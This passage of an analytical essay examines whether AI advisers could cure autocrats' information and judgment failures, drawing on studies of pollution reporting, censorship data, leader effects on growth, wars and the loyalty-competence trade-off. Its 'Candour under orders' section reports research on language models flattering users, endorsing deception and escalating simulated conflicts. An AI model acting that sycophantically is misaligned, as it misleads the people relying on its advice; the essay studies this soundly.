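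Cities automated their pollution monitoring on different days. Switching on an automatic monitor does not change the air, so if the reported figure jumps that day, the reporting must have changed. Greenstone and colleagues made 654 such before-and-after comparisons (regression discontinuities) and found that reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. A dust storm or a cold spell could not explain a rise across so many separate comparisons. If the new readings are right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

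An earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), also finds that cities under-reported more if they were poorer or if their actual pollution was higher. This is consistent with officials hiding more when they have more to hide, as Putkaradze's advisers do. Poorer cities may also have had worse instruments, so some of the 35% could be due to bad equipment rather than lies. Automation fixed both problems, so the distinction doesn't matter to a ruler who wants the true figure.

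After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. The new figures were therefore news to residents, who had been buying too little protection. The central government may have been less surprised, since it had distrusted the old figures enough to install the machines.

Conditions for the remedy were unusually good. PM10 is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure directly, unlike a colonel's loyalty. The central government wanted the measurements, and the only people with a motive to falsify them no longer recorded them, though they now had a motive to interfere with the instruments.

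### What an AI adviser adds to the sensors

An AI adviser can compare thousands of records that were never meant to be read together, whereas a sensor measures only one thing. Suppose a governor reports a record harvest, but the railways carried less grain out of his province than last year, the mills used less electricity, and villagers are petitioning for flour. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but all three together probably don't. A ministry could have made this check in principle, but it never had the staff to read a million petitions. The adviser can also spot implausible figures, such as forty counties all beating their target by exactly 2%.

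Cross-checking makes lying harder, because the governor must now falsify the railway's books as well as his own, and the railway reports to someone else.

An adviser without a career also avoids the trade-off between effort and honesty in Prendergast's model. The inspector needs a reward to make him work, and the reward makes him conform. An obedient AI system works because someone tells it to. Sycophancy could still make it conform, but that conformity wouldn't result from the need for a reward.

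Detecting false reports is also much easier than finding opponents, the task for which autocrats usually buy AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It catches nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

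False reports are more common than that. If 300 of 1,000 county reports are false and the system correctly classifies only 90% of each kind, it flags 270 false reports and 70 honest ones. Nearly four in five flags are correct, and a few dozen inspectors could follow up all 340 flagged reports.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true at a given accuracy, but a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would raise only about one false alarm in a population of a million. Their better argument is that no system can be that accurate, because people change their behaviour once they learn what it looks for. Dishonest officials will adapt too. If they know that the ministry checks reported harvests against rail freight, they can send out empty wagons and record them as full. But that costs more than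 altering a number on a form, so there should be less falsification.

The adviser can't read what nobody wrote down. Given the drilling log for the dam, it might notice that the holes were too far apart and ask for more, but it would not know about the limestone until somebody drilled them. It may also mistake copies of the same figure for independent confirmation. If a county's invented harvest figure goes into the tax return, the seed order and the storage plan, the three documents will agree because they all repeat it.

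Officials can also falsify a digital record directly. When depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest after a scandal at rural banks in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. An AI system relying on the health data would have wrongly classified the depositors as infected and missed the run on the banks.

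### Learning from frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested how repression affects what AI can learn. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* claims that citizens under repression hide what they think, so the data they produce contain less information and AI trained on those data performs worse. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls this a trade-off between repression and information.

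The political scientist Henry Farrell described the test in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company uses. The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and the loss was greatest in political crises, when people start saying what they had kept to themselves. Adding more Chinese data barely improved its accuracy, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it a good deal.

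Polling more people doesn't correct for citizens who hide their dislike of the ruler. Suppose that 40% of citizens dislike him and a quarter of those will admit it. A poll of a thousand people finds about 10% against him, and so does a poll of ten million, because a larger sample reduces only chance error. If he knew that only a quarter admit it, he could multiply the result by four. But he can't learn this from his polls, because he would also see 10% if everyone were honest and only 10% disliked him. In a crisis the share who speak openly jumps, so any correction he had worked out stops being valid.

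This problem may not extend fully beyond censorship. A censor has to recognise forbidden speech, which people hide most carefully, while an adviser who estimates coal stocks relies on records that fear distorts less, or at least differently. The Twitter result also suggests a partial remedy, because a general language model trained on a large amount of foreign text contains some of what domestic sources leave out. Yang (2023) observes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that autocracies draw valuable data from democracies in this way. But foreign text contains nothing about whether the farmers of one county have enough seed, and a regime that makes its developers filter out foreign views gives up part of the remedy.

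Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). They were responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that machine learning would turn the concentration of information from the great handicap of dictatorships into a decisive advantage.

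Police records can mislead a ruler through a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the ruler thinks the northern one is disloyal and sends three times as many police there. They record three times as many offences. An AI system trained on those records advises keeping three-quarters of the police in the north, so next year's records show the same gap. The ruler gets more data each year, but he can never learn from it that the two districts have the same amount of crime. In democracies, journalists and researchers sometimes find and publicise such errors, but few people in an autocracy can safely do so.

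Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's work as evidence for a closely similar argument. Yang's work supports the part about bad data, but it doesn't test the feedback loop, in which the ruler acts on the AI's output and his actions shape the next round of data. So the possibility that AI makes a regime more deluded than before rests on reasoning, and on experience with policing and similar systems in democracies.

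Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials and vendors distort the information that reaches leaders. Local authorities suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance systems overstate the reliability of their products. Because the output looks like hard data, leaders take it for knowledge. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that AI only masks the old knowledge problem of authoritarian regimes. This is persuasive for efforts to watch and control people, which supply most of their evidence, but it goes too far as a general claim. In the country from which they draw their main examples, the air monitors replaced a false number with a much better one.

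### Can local knowledge travel to the centre?

Even with honest officials, a ruler would face Hayek's objection that the centre cannot gather what people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection by turning know-how that used to stay in people's heads into data that can be copied, and by letting the centre process far more of those data at once.

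Their model has a head office and N local units, such as the cafés of a chain. Coordination by the head office multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ (unrelated to the inspector's λ), and α is the share of that value which the manager could realise alone. The head office can process only K units. Once local knowledge can travel, central control is certain to produce more than local control if

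λ > (N/K) · (1 + α · (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can process information from ten cafés, central control is sure to outperform local control only when coordination makes effort more than twelve times as valuable. If AI lets the office process information from all 100, coordination only has to make effort a little over 20% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some knowledge to stay local, including knowledge of rare situations with little data and cues that a person picks up on the spot, but they expect the share to shrink as AI improves.

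The early evidence they cite is from business. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its head office could see the sales of each item as they happened. This is a good case for centralisation, but the data were trustworthy because they came from customers paying for things, not from staff trying to impress the chairman. A ruler who fixes prices and rations goods would also get till data, but they would show what was on the shelves rather than what people wanted. The condition above does not depend on whether the local manager's data are honest, which is the main question for an autocrat.

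In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts the direction of the effect. He points out that a lot of know-how sits at headquarters, and that AI could carry it outwards and let local people manage without the centre. He also has reservations about applying a model of firms to command economies. In an autocracy, the spread of AI would make false reports harder to detect. A governor with a capable system of his own could generate a harvest report, freight records and petitions that all agree, which would defeat much of the cross-checking. The railway's own books would still contradict him, as long as they reached the centre without passing through his office.

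### How much is removable

An AI adviser is best placed to remove the ruler's ignorance of facts that an instrument can record and that the ruler wants to know. There is direct evidence for this from air pollution data, where about a quarter of a city's pollution was hidden in the official figures until machines took over the readings. The next most promising cases are facts that leave traces in several independent records. I expect AI to recover many of these, but no study of comparable quality shows it.

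 The obstacle in those cases is that officials control the records, so much depends on whether the ruler can collect them by separate routes.

Information that people deliberately conceal is harder for an AI adviser to obtain, and a more capable system may not help. Once citizens learn that a machine reads their private messages, they will start hiding things there too. A small honest sample would be more useful than any amount of this guarded material, as the Twitter posts were for Yang's censor, because the adviser could use it to estimate how much everyone else is hiding. The ruler could try to collect such a sample through anonymous surveys, but people would have to believe the surveys were anonymous, even though the same government taught them to keep quiet.

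An AI adviser could inform the ruler without informing the public, as a secret service does. A poor dictator who now tolerates newspapers because he needs information about his roads could close them and have the AI analyse satellite images and petitions instead. But he would lose what journalists find out, including from people who would never write to the state. He would also lose the publicity that makes governors afraid of being caught. Whether he ended up better informed would depend on how much of what he needs to know is visible in satellite images.

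## Judgment failure: the ruler's own errors

A ruler with honest monitors and good satellite images can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Economists can't use growth figures to separate such errors from ignorance or different goals, so they have begun with the simpler question of whether it matters who the ruler is.

### What changes when a ruler dies

Comparing growth under different leaders doesn't answer this, because slumps bring down leaders as well as regimes. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 usable cases since 1945. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

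Growth fluctuates anyway, so the test is whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually does in the same countries. J is the ratio of the two variances. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. If they do,

J = 1 + T · θ² / σ²

Here T is the number of years on each side (five), σ is the usual size of the yearly fluctuations in growth (about six percentage points), and θ is the extra annual growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. The formula treats the quality of successive leaders as unrelated. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats J was 1.62 and θ was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect among autocrats was strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them.

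Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. But growth slowed after other leaders' deaths, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. The result shows that autocrats differ from one another, but not that they make mistakes, because a new ruler brings different goals, sources of information and cabinet members as well as different judgment.

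The finding about autocrats is also fragile. In *Is newer better* (2009), the economist Simon Johnson and colleagues repeated 13 well-known growth studies with a revised edition of the Penn World Table, a standard source of international GDP figures. Nine results hardly changed, but four changed substantially, including Jones and Olken's. Easterly and Pennings report in *Shrinking dictators* (2017) that, with the revised figures, democratic leaders affect growth and autocrats don't.

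The same two economists then estimated each leader's contribution separately. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that education researchers use to rate teachers, whose pupils' test scores partly reflect luck. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the method credits a leader with

average growth above the norm × L² / (L² + σ²/T)

where T is now his years in office and L measures how much leaders really differ. Easterly and Pennings put L at 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in democracies. Yearly noise, σ, is 5.0 points in autocracies and only 2.6 in democracies. Suppose a leader governs for six years and growth runs three points above the norm. If he is a democrat, the formula credits him with about 1.5 of the three points. If he is an autocrat, it credits him with 0.9. To be reasonably sure that he made any difference at all,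 one would need growth about three points from the norm for the democrat and about seven for the autocrat.

Of 646 leaders who held office for at least three years, only 44 had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks highest. Lee Kuan Yew is also near the top of the list, and Mobutu Sese Seko is near the bottom. Deng Xiaoping is not on it, because Chinese growth is erratic and was also rapid under most other Chinese leaders.

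The gap between 1.35 and 1.04 is not statistically significant either. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that leaders of non-democratic countries are "not much more likely" to stand out as good or bad for growth. Growth figures are too noisy to reveal a ruler's bad judgment. Wars are better evidence, because somebody decides to start them on a known date and they often have a recognisable loser.

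### Which dictators lose their wars

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships at war, sorting them by whether the leader is a civilian or an officer and whether a group around him can remove him. The table gives her findings as Alexander Downes reports them in a set of reviews of the book, Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. The disputes in the table include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

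| Type | Leader | Who can remove him | Starts disputes | In war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Civilian elite | About as often as democracies | Wins about as often as democracies |
| Junta | Officer | Other officers | More often | No significant difference |
| Boss | Civilian | Nobody | More often | Loses more often |
| Strongman | Officer | Nobody | More often | Loses more often |

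Personalist rulers, whom Weeks calls bosses and strongmen, therefore look like poor judges of their chances. But they also survive defeat more often than other leaders, and this permits an explanation in which they judge perfectly well. Let V be what a ruler gains by winning, C what he suffers by losing, and p his chance of victory. War is worth the gamble for him if

p > C / (V + C)

If a ruler would lose his office and perhaps his life after a defeat, losing might be three times as bad for him as winning is good, and he should fight only when his chance of winning exceeds 75%. If he can expect to survive defeat, losing might be only a third as bad as winning is good, and he should fight whenever his chance exceeds 25%. The second ruler will start more wars and lose more of them, even if he judges his chances correctly every time.

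A ruler may also lose a war because his army is bad, even if his own reasoning is sound. Downes points out that rulers who fear a coup purge competent officers, forbid neighbouring units to communicate and allow little realistic training. Downes also thinks that Weeks overlooks civilian governments that answer to a powerful army, such as imperial Japan's, where officers may push a leader into war against his own judgment.

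A ruler who is defeated may have misjudged his chances, or he may have judged them accurately and gambled anyway. The defeat alone doesn't show which, so we need to know what he believed when he gave the order. The plan of attack sometimes reveals this.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In 2016 Dan Reiter, introducing reviews of Weeks's book, suggested that Russia would be less aggressive if its elite found a way to constrain Putin. The elite had found no way to do so by 24 February 2022, when Putin launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, recall that most analysts had thought Putin was bluffing, because a war would harm both sides so much that each had strong reasons to compromise.

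Egorov and Sonin write that Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported the war. They rely on journalism and other scholars' work, and outsiders can't check most of the private advice, but the public advice is easier to examine. At the end of January Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel general who chaired an association of officers, published an appeal against the war, warning that it would make Russians and Ukrainians mortal enemies. On 3 February Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had worked at the General Staff, correctly predicted in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would resist, that no single strike would break their army and that the West would send them weapons.

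Two weeks into the war, William Burns, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that Putin had assumed Ukraine was weak and easily intimidated, European governments were distracted and averse to risk, Russia's economy was protected against sanctions, and his modernised army would win quickly with few losses. Burns was hardly a neutral witness, but these assumptions fit the way Russia fought.

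Bad information probably contributed a good deal to the assumptions about Ukraine and the Russian army, since neither spies nor generals had much to gain by contradicting them. The assumptions about Europe and sanctions seem to be judgment failures as defined here. Russia held about $640 billion in reserves, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of it within days of the invasion. Putin almost certainly had the figures, but he seems to have concluded that nobody would dare to freeze the money, perhaps because Western governments had responded mildly when he annexed Crimea in 2014.

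Some of Putin's other beliefs look more foolish in hindsight than they were. In early February 2022 the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. American officials had good intelligence and no reason to fear Putin, and they overrated his army too. So autocracy isn't needed to explain why he believed in a quick victory, though it may be needed to explain why he disregarded the people who doubted it.

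Perhaps Putin made no error and wanted Ukraine at any cost. He kept fighting long after his attempt at a quick victory had failed. Reuters reported in September 2022 that he had also rejected a provisional deal, negotiated by his aide Dmitry Kozak, that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. The Kremlin denied the report. But a ruler may continue a war he regrets starting because admitting defeat looks more dangerous.

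Putin's preparations are better evidence of misjudgment. Russia sent armoured columns towards Kyiv without first calling up its reserves, and Putin ordered a mobilisation only in September. A ruler who expected a long war and was willing to fight one would have mobilised before he attacked. So however much Putin was willing to sacrifice for Ukraine, he misjudged the force he needed. Nobody outside his circle can say whether he would still have invaded had he foreseen the losses, so it is unclear how much good advice could have achieved.

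Egorov and Sonin's theory of the invasion of Ukraine does not include errors of judgment by the dictator. He is fully rational and always acts on what his adviser reports. He is badly informed because, having repressed his opponents, he fears losing power and chooses loyal advisers over able ones. But Egorov and Sonin also say that Putin set aside advice he disliked, which his choice of loyal advisers does not explain by itself.

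### Power and advice

Psychologists measure how far people take advice by asking them to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight they give to the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A ruler who expects a war to last 10 days, hears an estimate of 100 and settles on 28 has moved 18 of the 90 days toward the advice, giving it a weight of 20%.

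In four studies published in 2011, Kelly See and three colleagues found that people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgment. One study was a survey in which professionals rated their own power and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. The other three used estimation tasks, and in two of these the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. In the last study, the more powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

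Making people feel powerful for one laboratory session is a poor model of two decades in the Kremlin, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many psychological effects that depend on such brief manipulations. The workplace survey avoids this problem, but people who ignore advice may be more likely to rise to powerful positions in the first place.

If rulers do behave like this, better advisers will help them less than one might expect. Suppose that a ruler's own estimates have an average squared error of 100, and that his adviser is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. Giving the advice a weight of 50% would cut the ruler's error to 50, while giving it 20% would cut it only to 68. If he then finds an adviser whose average squared error is 25 but still gives the advice a weight of 20%, his error falls only from 68 to 65. Raising the weight to 80% would cut it to 20.

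### Can a machine judge better?

An AI adviser could improve a ruler's judgment only if it judged better than he does on the questions he gets wrong. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect that governments will soon consult AI systems on whether to go to war, though people will still make the final decision. Intelligence analysts already use such systems, and several AI companies now offer their models to the American armed forces for planning. Anyone can compare a system's forecasts with what happened, however it produced them, which weakens Erskine and Miller's warning that language models only predict which symbol is likely to come next and do not seek the truth.

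Language models do well on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing benchmark, ForecastBench, scores forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101, which was better than the general public but worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding forecasting records. Many ministers would score worse than both the model and the superforecasters. The institute estimated that, if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

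The questions in such contests have a deadline and usually many precedents, while a war of conquest between large European states has few. In January 2022, experts were writing that Putin was probably bluffing and that his army would win quickly if he invaded. A model trained on their writing might well have made the same predictions.

An AI adviser could still have helped with the logic of the plan, which required no secret intelligence. A ruler who finds each assumption likely can easily make the mistake of thinking that the whole plan is likely to succeed. Suppose that each of Putin's four assumptions had a 70% chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance that all four held would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The true figure would be higher because the assumptions were not independent. For example, a rapid Ukrainian collapse would have left Europe less time to react.

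There is less evidence on advice about strategy. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current ones would behave. Still, a good forecaster may give bad advice about what to do.

### Candour under orders

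An AI adviser may not point out a flaw in a ruler's plan even when it can detect one. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In the team's experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, talking to a flattering model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly.

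Approval of this kind can make the problem worse, because developers use people's ratings to train their models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, which the company said happened because it had relied too much on short-term feedback. That August it reported that GPT-5, its next major model, gave sycophantic answers in under 6% of tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that training can reduce sycophancy, and a government that owns a model could also use training to increase it.

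An AI adviser that doesn't flatter the ruler may still not tell him that a decision is a mistake, because he can instruct it not to consider that. Suppose he says that an operation will go ahead and asks for the best plan to take the capital in three days. The system could give him an excellent plan, and every statement in it could be true, without telling him that the operation is a mistake. If it raised the matter anyway, it would be disobeying him.

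A ruler can also get the answer he wants without giving any order. If an honest AI system gives a favourable answer one time in five, and he asks the same question five times in slightly different words, the chance of at least one favourable answer is about 67%. He can then keep that answer and ignore the others. This is harder to do with human advisers, who remember what they said and can alert others by resigning in protest.

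The ruler could try to bind himself by ordering the system to raise serious objections whatever he says later. But he could cancel the order when he no longer wanted to hear objections, which is when he would need it.

A machine does make it easier for a ruler to accept disagreement, because he can change his mind in front of it without anyone knowing that he was wrong. On 21 February 2022 Putin had his senior officials give their views on television, one by one, on recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Disagreement would have been a public challenge, which a ruler can't easily accept even if he sees that it is right.

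### Does the ruler listen?

The best field evidence on what people do with AI advice comes from small businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. One group got an AI mentor built on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp, and the control group got a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing well at the start gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

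Both groups used the mentor. An exploratory analysis of their messages tentatively suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they asked about harder problems. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might help both groups. But the experiment shows that access to a capable adviser can leave people worse off, and that the benefit depends on what they ask and how they use the answer. Although a ruler has the resources of the successful entrepreneurs, he asks harder questions than the struggling ones did.

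People who make predictions for a living may be bad at taking advice too. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals, who forecast regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and their accuracy suffered.

Erskine and Miller worry instead that leaders will defer too readily to a machine that sounds thoughtful. The same ruler could do both, dismissing the system when it contradicts him and citing it as objective proof when it agrees. He would then become more confident without becoming more accurate, and his generals would find it harder to argue with him. Nobody has tested this on heads of government, so it remains a guess based on how less powerful people behave.

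A ruler need not fear an AI adviser as a rival, though he may distrust its makers, especially if they are foreign. But See and colleagues traced the neglect of advice to confidence, and nothing about an AI adviser would make him less confident.

An adviser can only make a ruler better at pursuing what he already wants, even if the ruler listens. If there was a limit to what Putin would sacrifice for Ukraine, an adviser who convinced him in February 2022 of how much Russia would lose might have prevented the invasion. If there was no limit, the same adviser would have told him to mobilise before invading.

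## Incentive failure among advisers: loyalty chosen over competence

Rulers who want good advice often avoid appointing the people best able to give it, because able subordinates are more dangerous as well as more useful. Economists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Even an adviser with no wish to rule can betray the ruler, and the better he understands the situation, the better he can judge when to do so.

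Egorov and Sonin modeled this idea in a 2011 article, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A competent vizier can tell which plots against the ruler will succeed and joins only those, while a less competent one can't tell and stays loyal out of caution. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them called this a "toy model", like the simplified atom of school physics, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. The same caution applies to their later theory of "degenerate autocracy", which they built to explain decisions such as the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

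### What the adviser knows and what he stands to gain

In the later theory, a ruler faces an opponent and has to choose between a risky policy and a safe one, such as sending his best regiments to a border war or keeping them in the capital. If he is vulnerable and sends them away, he falls. If he keeps them at home, he survives but suffers a loss, C, which here would be a province. If he isn't vulnerable, he can send them without danger.

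The ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser to find out. Everything then depends on five quantities.

- q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable.
- θ is the adviser's competence, meaning the probability that he reads the situation correctly. It runs from 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 1.
- w is the wage that a loyal adviser receives.
- π is the punishment he suffers if he lied and the ruler survives to find out.
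- R is the reward he would get from the opponent if the ruler fell. The adviser knows his own R, while the ruler knows only how large such rewards tend to be.

An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe will tell him so, because a false alarm would gain him nothing. The temptation arises when he thinks the ruler is vulnerable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is right is then

a = qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

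If he hides the danger, he gets R with probability a and suffers π with probability 1 − a. If he reports it, the ruler takes the safe policy and pays him w. He therefore stays loyal as long as aR − (1 − a)π is no more than w, which rearranges to

R ≤ w + ((1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)) · (w + π)

The second term is the amount the adviser's own uncertainty adds to the price of his betrayal. It shrinks as he becomes more competent and disappears at θ = 1, where the price no longer depends on the punishment. Threats have no effect on a perfectly informed adviser because he betrays only rulers who are then certain to fall and can never punish him.

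The following figures are made up for illustration. The ruler is vulnerable one time in five (q = 0.2), the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. The reward R that an adviser would get from a change of ruler follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so most advisers would gain moderately and a few would gain a great deal. The ruler falls if he is vulnerable and the adviser either misses it, with probability q(1 − θ), or sees it and hides it, with probability qθ times the share of advisers whose R is above the threshold.

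| Competence (θ) | Chance that a perceived danger is real | Reward above which he betrays | Share who would hide the danger | Ruler's risk of falling | Risk if the adviser never betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 14.3 | 6% | 8.7% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 6 | 30% | 8.8% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 82% | 16.4% | 0% |

The least competent adviser is loyal because he doesn't trust his own judgment. The ruler is rarely vulnerable and the adviser is often wrong, so nearly three in four of the dangers he perceives are imaginary, and he would need an enormous reward to risk betraying the ruler over one. A perfectly competent adviser notices every danger but doesn't tell the ruler about most of them.

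A poor adviser also makes the ruler adopt the safe policy far too often. Suppose that policy loses him 16% of the stakes, meaning the difference in value to him between keeping power and losing it. His expected loss, as a share of the stakes, is then his risk of losing power plus 0.16 times how often he adopts the safe policy. With an adviser of competence 0.8, that is 8.8% + 0.16 × 22.4%, or about 12.4%. With the adviser of 0.6 it is 15.3%, and with the perfect one 17.0%. If he consulted nobody and always adopted the safe policy, he would lose 16%, so the perfect adviser is worse for him than none. The best choice is an adviser of about 0.8.

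A ruler could try to buy the perfect adviser's loyalty, but in this example he would have to raise the wage sixfold to make that man as loyal as the adviser of 0.8. He could also hire the ablest man and limit that man's power. In a model by McMahon and Slantchev (2015), which Egorov and Sonin mention, the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding his army, which leaves the country with a bad army despite its good general.

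### Repression raises the stakes

The risk a ruler takes in appointing an able adviser depends on what happens to him if he loses power. In nineteenth-century Mexico, the loss was often temporary. Egorov and Sonin count 54 leaders in that period, of whom 17 held office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. A ruler who expects to retire safely, or even to return to office, can risk appointing an able adviser who might betray him.

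In the model, executing a defeated opponent gives the ruler some peace, because a challenger is then no longer certain to appear in the next period. But it also gives him a permanent reputation. Whoever overthrows him will expect him to kill again if he returns to power, and will therefore kill him first. Because he now has more to lose, he chooses a more loyal adviser, which means a less competent one. And since his reputation can't get any worse, he has no reason to spare the next opponent and executes him too.

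Expectations alone can lead a country's rulers to execute defeated rivals. If every politician believes that losers will be killed whatever they did in office, a winner gains nothing by showing mercy, so the killings continue. Egorov and Sonin show that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. An equilibrium in which winners spare losers exists only under some conditions. It is easier to sustain when repression does little to prevent new challenges and when death is a heavy loss compared with the gains of office. The chain of executions can end if a ruler who has executed rivals dies naturally.

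The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which is small in the illustrative example. If the stakes grow by a third, the competence of the ruler's preferred adviser falls from 0.80 to about 0.78. If they grow by more than about 40%, the ruler stops consulting anyone and always takes the safe option. Other parameter values would give a steeper decline, but nobody has estimated the real ones.

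Egorov and Sonin conclude that a repressive ruler, with his weaker advisers, is more likely to make a fatal mistake. This doesn't follow for the decision in their model, because he accepts a weaker adviser in order to be safer. When the stakes rise by a third in the example, his risk of falling drops from 8.8% to 8.5%. His mistakes of both kinds together rise from 20% to 21.5% of decisions, because he plays safe more often when he has no need to.

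To explain disasters, Egorov and Sonin add the assumption that the adviser a ruler chose for his loyalty in a crisis also advises him on matters where nobody is thinking of treason. They believe that Nicholas II's inner circle failed to tell him how badly the First World War was likely to go, not that traitors misled him into it. This assumption is plausible, but their equations don't include it.

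### When the adviser wants the ruler's job

In the theory of degenerate autocracy, the adviser can only help somebody else take power. In a newer model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the adviser may attempt a coup himself, and if he succeeds, he faces the same problem with his own subordinates. The ruler can keep the adviser loyal by sharing the profits of holding power, but has to share more with a more competent adviser.

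Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, a preview of the paper, names three patterns after historical regimes. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man in his eight years as ruler of Uganda and often served as his own minister of defence. In the model, a ruler has no deputy when he is too incompetent to trust that he would win a contest for power, or when power is so profitable that any deputy would want to seize it. In the common case, the deputy is neither too able nor too incompetent, like Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Kemal Atatürk, who was very able himself, could rely on the equally gifted İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. Gehlbach calls such partnerships exceptional because they require the right deputy at the right time as well as an able ruler.

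If this is right, the rulers who most need good advice are the least able to employ anyone who could give it. Rulers with weak judgment would then tend to have weak advisers, and a growth regression could not easily separate the effects of the two.

### Do rulers really choose this way?

There is more theory than evidence on the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Alexei Zakharov's often-cited 2016 article presents a formal model in which competent subordinates have less to lose when a ruler falls, because they have better prospects under the next one.

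Egorov and Sonin cite five works as evidence from real appointments, including Bai and Zhou (2019) on Mao and the Cultural Revolution, Hassan (2017) on Kenya's security officers, and Mattingly (2024) on the Chinese army. Mattingly's study comes closest to a test because it compares appointments under different threats. He found that Chinese leaders favour officers with ties to them when they feel threatened at home, and more competent officers when the threat comes from abroad. A ruler who merely liked to promote his friends would have no reason to choose differently depending on the threat.

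Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that among the leaders of Chinese provinces, economic growth improved the chance of promotion more for those with a personal connection to the top leadership. This can still fit a trade-off between loyalty and competence if connections guarantee loyalty, since a ruler can safely reward ability in people he already trusts. But he may also be better at judging the ability of people he has worked with, because he knows more about them.

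Anecdotes about Russia also fit the theory. Egorov and Sonin report that Putin has relied increasingly on old personal connections and has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. These appointees may still be competent, though, and nobody can observe how the people he passed over would have done. Some long-serving dictators also appoint competent people, as Francisco Franco did when he brought in economic reformers in the late 1950s, about two decades after he took power in Spain. Egorov and Sonin reply that this followed a drastic fall in repression, as their theory requires.

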